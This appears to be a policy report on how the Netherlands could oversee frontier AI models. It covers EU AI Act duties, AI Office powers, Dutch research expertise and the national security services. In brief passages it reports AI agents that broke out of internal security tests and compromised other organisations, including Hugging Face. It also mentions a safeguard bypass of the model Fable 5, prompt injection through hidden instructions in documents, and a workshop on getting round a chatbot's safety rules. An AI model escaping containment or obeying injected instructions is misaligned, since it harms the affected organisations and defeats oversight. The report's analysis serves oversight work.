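Blom also wants the ministries to attract foreign companies' research laboratories, not just their sales offices. An American developer's laboratory would bring the kind of people the Netherlands lacks, and some might later move to a Dutch institute. But the laboratory would not reduce Dutch dependence, because its models would remain subject to American export controls.

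NADI could pay for better testing methods, but the programme Aerdts has agreed to explore is about AI infrastructure, especially chips and the tools to design and make them. The national investment institution would contribute least, because a public test of a dangerous model rarely earns a return. The institution is also by far the largest item in the table, while the ELLIS institute has no budget, though it would cost perhaps a two-hundredth as much.

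### Capability and oversight

The main objection to the fourth position is that building AI does not by itself provide oversight. The United States has more frontier developers and computing power than any other country. Yet its government acted on a finding by researchers at Amazon, and then disagreed with Anthropic about how serious that finding was. Anthropic has pointed out that the industry has no agreed standard for judging the severity of such a bypass, and more data centres would not have produced one.

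Public investment can also make oversight harder. A government that has put money into a developer wants it to succeed, and may be more reluctant to delay its models. The Commission would face this problem with the Frontier AI initiative, because it is helping to set up the developer and would later supervise its general-purpose models through the AI Office. The two tasks can be kept apart within the Commission, but this has to be arranged before the first model is ready.

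Supporters of the Delta Plan can reply that they never offered capability as a substitute for oversight. In Delta Instituut's *Because the future doesn't build itself*, some of the plan's co-authors recall that they also argued for an AI impact and security institute. Supporters can add that any such institute needs experts, who go where there is interesting work and enough computing power. This reply is convincing, but it is a reason to build capability and oversight at the same time, not to build capability first.

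The British experience supports the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to test the safeguards of Fable 5, an American model, before its release, so a state can help to judge a frontier model without owning one. The British government can also recruit near the laboratories, because London is one of the cities where Blom sees researchers gathering. But the institute's testing did not stop British users from losing access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else.

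Capability is thus more necessary for bargaining than for judging. Even for bargaining, an open model could serve as a fallback instead of a European frontier model. A ministry that has downloaded an open model and runs it on a Dutch computer can keep using it whatever Washington decides. As long as open models stay close to the best closed ones, smaller sites for running models would give the Netherlands much of the security it wants from a European Fable. If developers stop releasing their best models openly, the open models available will gradually fall behind, and the case for the Frontier AI initiative will become much stronger.

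Timing also counts against putting capability first. The Groningen supercomputer will not be fully available until 2028, and NADI still has to be set up. A small testing team could start sooner by applying for time on EuroHPC machines in other countries, which the ministry has suggested as an interim option for Groningen's future users. The cabinet could reserve part of the Groningen machine for that team during procurement, which should be easier than taking computing time away from companies and universities in 2028.

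## What EU law leaves a member state to do about frontier models

Under the AI Act, only the Commission can order the developer of a frontier model to change it, even if a Dutch team has tested the model and found it dangerous. The government accepts this in its plan and concentrates on AI in use, while advocates of a safety institute still want Dutch testers.

The Netherlands cannot set up its own supervisor of OpenAI or Anthropic, but national regulators still supervise most of the products that other companies build on those models, and they can ask the European Commission for information or action. Member states also remain responsible for national security.

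### What developers have to do

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, but the extra duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

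There are four extra duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things, and the provider has to document the tests.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, without undue delay.
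- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattacks.

These come on top of duties for every general-purpose model, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation available for ten years.

Providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until European standards exist. Those that do not follow the code must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance, so a developer could follow the code and still break the law.

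The duties leave most of the testing to the developer, and none of these articles requires it to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. That is the best legal argument for having public testers, though they need not be in the Netherlands.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and other information from a provider, and the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can demand access through an API, which lets testers' software query the model directly, or by other means, including access to the source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the tests.

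The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* also dates the Office's powers over AI systems to 2 August. These powers go further in some respects. The Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the same €10 billion company, the maximum is almost €1.4 million a day.

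The articles on models contain no comparable power to enter premises. The Office learns about a model largely from the documents and access that the developer provides under threat of a fine. An inspection right would be of limited use, because it would cover only premises in the EU and the leading developers do much of their work in the United States.

### How the Omnibus changed Article 75

Article 75 divides the supervision of AI systems between the EU and the member states. It originally let the AI Office monitor a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the underlying model. The Omnibus made this competence exclusive, extended it to more systems and added exceptions that leave some systems under the supervision of national regulators.

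National regulators must now help the Office where necessary. Dutch inspectors could, for example, carry out an investigation in the Netherlands on its behalf, using their powers under Dutch law. The Office must notify the national regulator before banning or restricting a system on that country's market.

The amended Act gives national regulators three ways to ask the Commission for help:

| What the regulator wants | Condition | What the Commission must do |
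|---|---|---|
| Information about a model | The regulator cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it, despite all appropriate efforts | Supply what the AI Office considers relevant within 30 days |
| Action against a system that the AI Office supervises | Well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement | Within four months, announce an investigation or explain why there will be none |
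| Action against the provider of a model | The regulator needs it for its own tasks, and it is proportionate | No deadline |

The Omnibus added the four-month deadline but left the first route unchanged. That route is useful but narrow, because it requires an investigation into a high-risk system and the Office decides which information is relevant. It will matter little before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

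A national authority can also ask the developer directly for the model's technical documentation, but if the developer refuses, only the Commission can enforce the duty to provide it.

The late Dutch bill weakens these routes to influence over frontier AI as well as supervision at home. Requests for action against a system must go through the national contact point, and the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat plans to give that role to the RDI. Until the regulators formally receive their supervisory task, it is doubtful that any of them could use the new procedure.

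### General-purpose systems with a high-risk use

Users can use some general assistants directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as grading exams. If a regulator has good reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, the regulator must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it and inform the other regulators and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented.

The Dutch regulator can also take its own measures against a Dutch company that built the assistant on a licensed model. If the model's developer made the assistant, the regulator can only contribute evidence and supervise the school that uses it.

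### Reports of serious incidents

The developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not specify when a report to national authorities is appropriate, so the Netherlands cannot count on receiving one.

The Omnibus is more precise about high-risk systems that the Office supervises. The developer reports to the Office, which passes the relevant information to the regulator of the member state where the developer or its legal representative is based. If an American developer's representative is in Dublin and its system causes an incident in Rotterdam, the Office informs the Irish regulator. It may also inform the Dutch regulator, but this provision does not require it to.

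Some dangerous events may not require a report. Osborne Clarke's text defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that breaks into a grid operator's network but is stopped before the power fails might not meet that definition.

The Act also excludes testing and development before a model comes onto the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report incidents like those Senator Nicolaï raised, in which models broke out of internal tests and compromised other organisations.

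### The Board and the scientific panel

The Netherlands has one seat on the AI Board, like every other member state. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings but has no vote. The Board advises on enforcing the rules for models, and the Office must consult it before evaluating a model. The Board can influence the Office's choice of models and tests, but it cannot order an investigation. A Dutch representative would have more to contribute if the Netherlands had its own test results than if it had only the developer's published report.

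The scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Member states cannot issue these alerts, but they can give the Board their opinions on them. The Commission may decide not to use its powers even after an alert.

A member state can also call on the panel's experts to support enforcement, though it may have to pay them at a rate equivalent to the Commission's. For a country with few specialists, this could be a cheap way to get help with a difficult case. The Commission must also designate EU testing facilities that give regulators technical advice on request. Both arrangements serve supervision under the Act, so they are unlikely to help an intelligence service that wants to know what a model can do.

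The Commission selects the panel's experts and must ensure fair geographical representation, but the experts may not take instructions from anyone, so any Dutch members would not represent the Netherlands. They would still be useful contacts for a Dutch institute that wanted to know which tests the panel trusted.

### National security

The AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of organisation carries out the work. The Dutch intelligence services, or a civilian institute that the state had entrusted with a national security task, could therefore test how a frontier model might help an attacker, and would not need the EU's permission.

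The Act's separate exclusion for military and security systems covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes, so the Act still applies to a chatbot used by both an intelligence service and millions of consumers. If the Dutch government tried to ban such a product for everyone on national security grounds, it would probably have to defend the ban before the EU courts.

This exclusion leaves the state free to test models, but does not give it a right to demand an unreleased one. The state also cannot rely on the Commission's files, because information that the Office collects with its new powers over AI systems may serve only the purposes of the Act, and everyone who applies the Act must respect confidentiality. A Dutch threat assessment would therefore need its own source of information about the model.

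### A Dutch bank with an American model

Suppose a Dutch bank builds a credit-scoring system on an American frontier model to assess loan applications. The AI Office supervises the American company as provider of the model. The bank is the provider of the credit-scoring system, because it developed the system and uses it under its own name.

The Act makes the financial supervisor responsible for that system, and the draft bill assigns that role to the AFM and DNB. They would still be responsible if the bank had trained its own model, because of the exception for financial institutions.

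If the AFM suspected that the system unfairly rejected applicants from certain neighbourhoods, it could demand the bank's documentation and the data used to develop the system. It could see the source code only if this was necessary to assess compliance and other checks had not been enough. If the cause lay in the American model, the AFM could ask the developer for the technical documentation and then, if necessary, the Office for the missing information.

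The AFM could order the bank to correct the system or stop using it, but it could not make the American company retrain the model. The bank could complain to the Office if it thought the developer had broken the rules, for instance by withholding information the bank needed to build a safe system.

If the American company instead sells the bank a finished credit-scoring system based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the company for both the model and the system, while the AFM and DNB would supervise the bank's use of the system. This is because the exception for financial institutions covers only systems that they provide themselves.

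### A public body with its own model

If a Dutch public body released a general-purpose model, as the organisations behind GPT-NL intend to do, the AI Office would supervise that body, because a public authority can be a provider under the Act even if its model is free. Neither the AP nor the RDI could enforce the rules for the model.

Under the Act's definitions, a provider places a model on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. A public body that shared a model purely for research might therefore argue that it had not placed the model on the market. That argument would be weaker if companies could build products on the model.

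If the body published the model under a genuinely open licence, along with its parameters and information about its design and use, it would not have to supply the standard technical documentation. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption would not apply if the model posed a systemic risk, which is unlikely for a project with GPT-NL's budget.

A chatbot that the same body built on its model would normally fall under the AI Office as well. If an investigation involved a public authority's data or AI system, the Dutch regulator would have to assist. A municipality that used the chatbot would be a separate deployer, so the AP would supervise its use. The AI Office would therefore supervise the developer of a Dutch public model more closely than any Dutch regulator could, even if only Dutch municipalities used the model.

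### Is the Commission independent and strong enough?

In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, PRO pointed out that AI regulation is part of the Commission's negotiations with the United States, where political power and the power of technology companies are closely connected. It asked whether supervision of the largest models would be vulnerable to lobbying and political pressure, and how the cabinet would guarantee independent supervision.

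Aerdts's letter of 31 August, which answered D66's questions about Fable and Mythos, comes closest to a reply. She wrote that developers must map systemic risks and look for vulnerabilities in their models, and that the AI Office considers these risks in its supervision. This explains what the Office supervises but does not address PRO's concern about independence.

The text of the Act gives that concern some support, because at each stage the Commission may act but does not have to. The Commission also negotiates with the American government, whose country's developers it might fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but only after the Commission has imposed one.

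There are some safeguards. The panel's experts are independent and can put a warning on record, and the Board hears about alerts and the measures that follow. PRO did not identify a case that the Commission had dropped under American pressure. National supervision would not remove the problem either. The AP is more independent from politicians than the AI Office, but the Dutch government would be easier to threaten over trade than the Commission, which has the whole EU market behind it.

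A modest improvement would be to require a reasoned answer when a national regulator asks for action against a model, as the Omnibus now does for AI systems. The Commission has to report by August 2028 on possible changes to the Act's supervision, which would be a good opportunity for the cabinet to propose this.

JA21 asked whether the system is well enough equipped to supervise large international providers. The amended Act requires adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure. In the recitals, which explain the law but do not bind the Commission, EU legislators ask for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but set no minimum number.

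By early November 2026, the Office had held its enforcement powers for only three months. Even if a national regulator had asked it to investigate a system on the first day, the Office would have had until 2 December to reply. Three months is too short to judge how firmly it will act against a major developer, so the cabinet has little basis yet for assuming that the Office will find every serious problem.

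### The legal effect of Dutch tests

A Dutch institute's test of a frontier model would have no direct legal effect. The Commission can ask a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only where an evaluation under the AI Act has raised serious and substantiated concern. An institute with alarming results would therefore first have to persuade the AI Office to evaluate the model.

Good evidence could make that more likely. The Dutch representative could present it to the Board, the institute could send it to the scientific panel, and a regulator could attach it to a request for action. The Commission could also appoint Dutch testers as independent experts for its own evaluation if they met the requirements, including independence from AI providers. Their work would then be part of the official investigation.

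A test could have more immediate consequences for products built on the model. For example, if the test gave a Dutch regulator sufficient reason to believe that a recruitment tool endangered fundamental rights, the regulator would have to evaluate the tool. If the tool broke the rules, the regulator could give its provider at most fifteen working days to correct it. If the provider did not, the regulator could restrict the tool on the Dutch market or have it withdrawn.

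Other member states could object within three months, and the Commission would then decide whether the Dutch measure was justified. If it was, every member state would have to take appropriate restrictive measures too. A Dutch test could therefore affect a product throughout the EU, although the underlying model would remain available. Dutch regulators cannot use this procedure for products that the AI Office supervises exclusively, and they cannot use it at all until the implementation bill takes effect.

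## How much frontier AI expertise the Netherlands has

The Netherlands can use tests of frontier models to influence the AI Office only if someone in the country can run them. Outside the regulators, many researchers in the country study whether AI is fair, explainable and lawful, but far fewer visibly work on how the most capable models could help an attacker. TNO, the applied research organisation, comes closest to doing that work.

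The cabinet's own goal is fairly modest. According to Rijksoverheid, the AI vision aims for enough knowledge and capacity to keep access to important technology and make independent choices, but not for complete independence. For frontier models, five subjects matter most:

- Dangerous-capability testing would be a safety institute's main work.
- Alignment research tries to make models reliably do what people intend.
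- Interpretability research examines the inside of a model to find out how it produces its output.
- Model security protects a model against manipulation and theft.
- Compute governance uses developers' need for chips and computing power to control what they build.

Dutch researchers are better known for work on fairness, privacy, the algorithms that public bodies use, and explainability, which means making an AI decision understandable to the people it affects.

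### TNO

TNO's specialists in AI and cybersecurity work with vulnerability researchers to study how well advanced models can attack computer systems, according to its *Cybersecure AI*. Advocates of a Dutch safety institute want almost exactly this kind of research. But TNO mentions the work only briefly and gives no results or team size, so it could be a serious programme or a part-time project for a few people.

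TNO and its partners developed ProViLE, an open-source red-teaming tool. An organisation first works out how someone might attack its chatbot, such as by hiding an instruction in a document that the chatbot will read. ProViLE then helps it write attack prompts and judge the responses. The prompts are tailored to the organisation's application and data, because general tests often miss weaknesses that depend on context. A ministry could use ProViLE before letting a frontier model work on its files, but would learn little about how dangerous the same model would be if an attacker used it.

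TNO practises testing AI models on GPT-NL, looking for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. Because TNO helped develop the model, its testers can trace a problem back to the training data, which outsiders cannot do with Fable 5. Five organisations began trying out a beta version of GPT-NL in late February 2026, and a wider commercial release was due in the second half of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026).

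The economic affairs ministry also asked TNO how policymakers should make decisions when AI develops faster than the evidence about it. In response, TNO recommended further exploration of a Dutch AI security institute. TNO has some stake in this recommendation, since it would be an obvious partner for such an institute, but the ministry would have trouble finding an adviser who knew the subject and had no stake in the outcome.

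### The AI Office's contract with Dutch experts

The AI Office has hired outside groups to help it assess general-purpose models. One group includes TNO, Algorithm Audit (a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias) and academics from Leiden University. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced the project, which runs until the end of 2028 and also involves the University of Oxford.

The group works on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination, which depend on how people and institutions use a model as well as on the model itself. The partners will model these risks, build tools for checking compliance and evaluate models when the Office needs it. TNO leads the selection of technical tools.

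The contract is the best evidence that Dutch expertise is useful for frontier AI governance, because the authority that supervises the largest models chose to pay for it. But the Office chose these partners for a subject in which the Netherlands was already strong. A different consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, won the part of the tender on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026), a partner in that consortium, does not name TNO or Algorithm Audit among the members. SecureBio will contribute a virology test and compare models' scores with human experts' scores. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will also assess frontier models. Dutch groups may still be involved in other parts of the tender, such as the one on cyberattacks.

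*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety organisations to bid, puts the budget for sociotechnical risks at €1.2 million, compared with €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control. Over three years, the €1.2 million comes to €400,000 a year, which would pay for fewer than three full-time specialists at €150,000 each, divided among at least seven partners in several countries.

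### Universities and research institutes

Dutch universities have much larger AI programmes, but these mostly concern the responsible use of AI in particular sectors. The OECD lists three large ones:

- AiNed, with €189 million of public money, helps companies and public institutions to use AI. It also pays for research grants.
- NOLAI, a ten-year programme at Radboud University in Nijmegen, develops and studies AI for schools, with €91 million.
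- ROBUST, also a ten-year programme, has €45 million and works on AI that is accurate, reliable, repeatable, resilient and safe.

Utrecht University describes ROBUST projects in health, logistics, media, food and energy, although ROBUST sounds closest to frontier AI safety. A hospital needs a diagnostic system that gives consistent answers, whereas testing a frontier model for cyber risks means finding out what it can do at its best, even if it succeeds only once in twenty attempts.

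Utrecht also takes part in the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, where researchers from six universities, including VU Amsterdam, Delft and Groningen, design AI that works with people instead of replacing them. This work could help people oversee AI agents, though overseeing an agent that tries to avoid oversight is harder.

Dutch expertise in interpretability is stronger. Researchers from Amsterdam, Tilburg, Groningen and elsewhere study how neural networks for text and speech work internally in a project called InDeep. Their methods apply to language models in general, but most require access to a model's parameters, so researchers can study open models much more closely than Fable 5. AI Safety Amsterdam, a group with ties to the University of Amsterdam, also has a small team of master's students working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a network responsible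 for a particular behaviour.

The Netherlands also has useful expertise outside AI research. VUSec, a security group at VU Amsterdam, is known for finding flaws in processors, and that knowledge could help protect the machines that store a valuable model. Statisticians at CWI, the national research institute for mathematics and computer science, have developed methods that let researchers keep adding test runs until the result is clear without raising the risk of a false conclusion. These methods suit model evaluation, where each run costs money and the same prompt can produce different results.

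Utrecht University has also opened an AI Lab for Cybersecurity with the city's university of applied sciences. The lab studies how AI can strengthen digital infrastructure, which recent hacks of companies such as the telecom provider Odido have made more urgent. It focuses on defence, but people who learn there how AI finds weaknesses could also judge how much AI helps attackers.

### Law, ethics and advice to government

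The Netherlands has more experts in law and ethics. Tilburg University has a large institute for law and technology, and Leiden now advises the AI Office through the consortium. AiNed funds ELSA Labs, where researchers study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI with companies, public bodies and citizens. These groups can explain when a company must legally disclose a risk, but they need technical colleagues to establish whether the risk exists.

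The WRR, the scientific council that advises the government on long-term policy, published its main report on AI in 2021. The report compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, technologies that changed society only after people had adapted institutions and infrastructure to them. It gave the government five tasks, including correcting myths about AI, involving citizens and strengthening the country's international position. The report makes a good case against leaving AI to engineers. But it appeared a year before ChatGPT, and a minister who has to respond to a dangerous new model needs more specific advice.

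The Rathenau Instituut advises parliament on technology and has commented on the coalition's AI plans. Clingendael's *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI could increase threats to national security.

Ministers also order studies directly. A former state secretary for digitalisation asked TNO for a forecast of the digital future and sent the results to the House in December 2025, according to an answer published by the Tweede Kamer. In 2024, TNO had already mapped the overlap between cybersecurity and AI for policymakers, setting out the subfields, the state of knowledge in each and the organisations involved. That study would give the government a starting point if it wanted to find security specialists for a testing team.

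Expert advice can take a long time to have any effect. Scientists from the University of Amsterdam, Delft, Twente, TNO and the WRR wrote factsheets on how the Netherlands could depend less on others for AI, and stressed talent and investment as well as computing power. The responsible ministers approved a reply, but the cabinet fell before they sent it. According to an internal note published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), officials then had to ask the new ministers for approval. Such a delay matters little for advice about long-term investment, but a warning about a new model could be out of date before the cabinet answered it.

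AIC4NL, the national AI coalition, is more a network than a source of research. According to *Fiche* (van Weel, 2025), the coalition's seven regional hubs connect smaller companies with knowledge institutions, and its working groups cover particular sectors. A safety institute could use it to find companies willing to share incidents or test a product, but would have to look elsewhere for people who can evaluate a frontier model.

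### Civil society and student groups

Algorithm Audit is the best example of a Dutch organisation moving from public-sector algorithms towards frontier AI. It investigated how DUO, the student finance agency, selected students for fraud checks, and now works for the AI Office on general-purpose models. Bits of Freedom specialises in privacy, platforms and litigation, including a case against Meta.

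The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, works on risks to humanity's survival. Its most relevant work is on compute governance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international rules and sets out its own treaty. Developers that wanted to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

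The case for using computing power is that authorities can detect it, measure it and deny it to a developer, because few companies supply advanced chips. Choosing the threshold is difficult, and the proposals in the review range from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The highest figure comes from PauseAI, a protest movement that started in the Netherlands and wants to halt the development of the most powerful models. That figure is also the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A treaty's threshold, like the Act's, would need regular revision. Some researchers cited in the review would revise it every couple of months, which is probably too often for a treaty conference.

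This is useful policy research by a small organisation. But to enforce such a treaty, governments would also need engineers who could verify how a data centre uses its chips.

The local AI safety groups mainly train newcomers. Alexander Müller, a master's student in Groningen, directs Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), which has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. At a workshop in September 2026, SAIN Utrecht taught people without programming experience to get round a chatbot's safety rules. The chapter also offers courses in technical safety and governance for those who want to continue. AI Safety Amsterdam's Research Hub matches students with supervisors.

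These groups are small and depend partly on foreign money. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen received a grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that wanted to support student groups. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, the event that launched the Dutch Network for AI Safety, had 37 registrations. An older post, *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, names student groups in five cities and says they had only occasional, informal contact until then. Their members could be good junior recruits in a few years if experienced researchers are available to supervise them.

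### Strong and thin subjects

The ratings below are a judgement based on visible work, so they may not reflect researchers with the right skills who publish under other headings or do classified work.

| Subject | Dutch work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | TNO's research on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | Thin; little visible work on biological risks |
| Alignment | Student projects; TNO's safety work on GPT-NL | Thin |
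| Interpretability | InDeep; a student team in Amsterdam | Good academic base, mainly useful for open models |
| Model security | TNO's red teaming; VUSec; the Utrecht lab | Good base in cybersecurity |
| Compute governance | Existential Risk Observatory | Thin; mostly policy research |
| Fairness | Algorithm Audit; TNO's Dutch bias benchmark | Strong |
| Explainability | ROBUST; Hybrid Intelligence Centre | Strong |
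| Privacy | Law faculties; Bits of Freedom | Strong |
| Public-sector algorithms | Algorithm Audit; ELSA Labs; police and forensic laboratories | Strong |

The last row reflects a great deal of practical experience. *Bundeling van AI praktijkvoorbeelden inzichten en succesfactoren*, a collection of examples from the Dutch security network HSD, includes the National Police Lab AI and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which analyses data for criminal cases. People there know how to keep sensitive data secure and document a method well enough to defend it in court, and both skills would be valuable in a testing team.

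### How large is the gap?

There is no good count of the people in the Netherlands who could evaluate a frontier model. Even spending on AI is hard to establish, because the government has spread its AI policy over broader digital programmes, as the OECD noted. The government's target of one million digital professionals can't be used to estimate how many such evaluators there are, since it covers everyone from network managers to programmers.

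Dutch participation in international research is only a rough guide to the country's frontier AI expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a Dutch representative on its advisory panel. But the panel's members, nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, give technical feedback and do not write the report, and many of these countries do little frontier research. The number of writers working at Dutch institutions would be a better measure.

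Vacancies show more clearly what kind of expertise public bodies are paying for. One doctoral position advertised on IamExpat is at a joint laboratory of Delft University of Technology and the police. The laboratory had already hired four other doctoral students to study AI-assisted decisions. The new student will spend a fifth of their time at the police's strategy and innovation division. One vacancy cannot represent the labour market, but the arrangement is worth copying. Five doctoral students who each spent a day a week at a safety institute would give it the equivalent of one full-time researcher, and some might stay after graduating.

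The evidence on emigration is also weak. Blom knows the field, and his account of researchers leaving for San Francisco and London is plausible, but he was also asking for money to keep them in the Netherlands. Data on where people with Dutch AI doctorates work five years after graduating would show whether the main problem is training too few specialists or losing them.

The Cyber Security Raad nevertheless thinks the gap is serious. In March 2026 it warned that the country was not well enough prepared for AI-driven cyberattacks, according to HSD's *Dutch Cyber Security Council Calls for Investment in AI and Cybersecurity Resilience* (2026). Aerdts has also argued for investment in science. At the opening of Leiden's academic year on 31 August, she said research sometimes cannot keep up with the decisions ministers have to make, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Aerdts*.

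The cabinet could get a much better estimate during its review of in-house technical knowledge by asking TNO, the universities and the security services how many of their staff have designed or run a dangerous-capability test, and how many of those could be available within a year. If fifteen are available, it can start a testing team by moving them, but if only three are, it will have to recruit abroad or train people first.

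### Can existing experts move to frontier models?

Some can, particularly if they study how models behave rather than the limits of what models can do. For example, EU-Agent-Bench, which Müller worked on, examines how well AI agents based on large language models follow EU law, and in what circumstances. Such a test gives an agent an ordinary task that it could complete lawfully or unlawfully, such as sorting customer files, and checks what it does. Asking the agent what the law requires would not be enough, because it might state the rule correctly and still break it.

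Testing whether AI agents break the law takes lawyers who can specify when an action is illegal and engineers who can build a realistic task. The Netherlands has plenty of such lawyers. The testers can use publicly available models. The results matter to any Dutch company that lets an agent handle personal data. The work is also close to alignment research, because the agent may have to choose between finishing its task and respecting a limit.

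TNO's experience with bias and accuracy is useful for the same reason. *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026), by TNO consultant Marianne Witte-Schaaphok, describes problems that every evaluator faces: models answer the same question differently, experts disagree about what counts as a good answer, and a model may have seen the test during training. TNO addresses these problems with a repeatable procedure that combines benchmarks, human judges and language models that assess other models. Someone who has built such a procedure for a municipality's chatbot already has some of the expertise a frontier testing team needs.

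Dangerous-capability testing requires more. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer difficult questions about viruses is probably not much help in making one, but that a person without laboratory experience may still fail to make anything dangerous even with a model that answers them all correctly. Righetti therefore suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial that measures whether a model helps non-experts with the practical work.

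Such a trial would need virologists, a secure laboratory and an ethics committee. A fairness researcher could help with the statistics but could not decide which tasks were realistic or safe to include. Cyber tests are an easier starting point for the Netherlands, because it already has vulnerability researchers and the tests can run on isolated computers. Many of these specialists would still have to learn to build a harness that brings out a model's full ability.

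A realistic first goal for the Netherlands is a national report like Norway's. In August 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula published *State of AI in Norway: "Evaluation is what makes us robust"*, which covers the centre's own Norwegian tests of 21 language models and reviews the safety documents that frontier developers had published. TNO, Algorithm Audit and a few university groups could probably produce a similar report using Dutch-language tests and EU law. Adding a cyberattack test on open models would show whether the same people could also handle harder work.

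## What the cyber centre and the intelligence services can cover

The Netherlands already has public bodies that deal with hackers, spies and terrorists. If they can handle the most severe AI risks, a separate testing institute may be unnecessary. They are reasonably well equipped to respond to cyberattacks, but none of them visibly measures what a new model can do, and it is unclear which Dutch body would be responsible for risks from biological weapons or loss of control. Some of their technical staff work in secret, so the country may have more frontier AI expertise than outsiders can see.

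### Four security bodies

- **The NCSC**, part of the justice ministry, warns organisations about flaws in software, advises them on protection and helps them during incidents. It also coordinates with foreign partners when an incident crosses borders.
- **The AIVD**, the civilian intelligence and security service, investigates threats such as espionage, terrorism and cyberattacks by other states.
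- **The MIVD** is its military counterpart and belongs to the defence ministry.
- **The NCTV**, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, prepares policy at the justice ministry. For example, the letterhead of the cabinet's answers to the House on cybersecurity, in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beantwoording Kamervragen schriftelijk overleg* (2026), names the NCTV's cybersecurity department.

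The NCSC's work is growing. The government planned to merge it with two smaller cyber organisations and have it serve every organisation in the country from 2026. A House committee asked which budgets six ministries would permanently transfer to the NCSC from 2027 for its tasks under the new Cybersecurity Act (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Senators quoted in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Antwoorden op de schriftelijke vragen* (2026) say the government has acknowledged a large shortage of cybersecurity specialists. The NCSC is therefore unlikely to have a spare team to test models.

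### The 2024 analysis and what followed

In December 2024 the AIVD, the MIVD and the NCTV published *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, a joint analysis of AI and national security. They did not consider AI that could take control over people a threat to national security "for now", and thought it very unlikely to become one. They expected people who deliberately misused AI to matter more in the following years. Nicolaï quoted the conclusion on loss of control in his Senate questions of September 2026.

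This view was reasonable in 2024, and it suits organisations that mostly follow people, groups and states with hostile intentions. The incidents Nicolaï cited do not refute it. OpenAI's agents did not take control over people when they broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. However, no hostile person had sent the agents there, and the 2024 forecast paid little attention to that kind of harm. No revised forecast is known as of 8 November 2026.

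The closest thing to an update is the November 2025 Clingendael report by Gomes and colleagues, written for the AIVD and the RDI. It describes three possible futures for the next five years. In the first, powerful open models spread to states, criminals and terrorists. In the second, AI agents become part of daily life and disrupt the labour market and international relations. In the third, Europe depends entirely on American or Chinese systems. The report explicitly leaves out artificial general intelligence, which it loosely defines as AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as humans across most tasks. This kept the scenarios close to existing technology, but the report therefore gave the AIVD little analysis of loss of control.

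Clingendael made seven recommendations to the Netherlands and the EU:

- License and restrict autonomous machines that people could use as weapons, such as advanced drones.
- Require independent checks of software updates for machines that can move by themselves.
- Protect public debate against disinformation, through education, rapid alerts and firm enforcement of EU law.
- Prevent discrimination by algorithms, and keep people in charge where fairness is uncertain.
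- Give people a right to human contact in certain situations, such as a right to a human judge.
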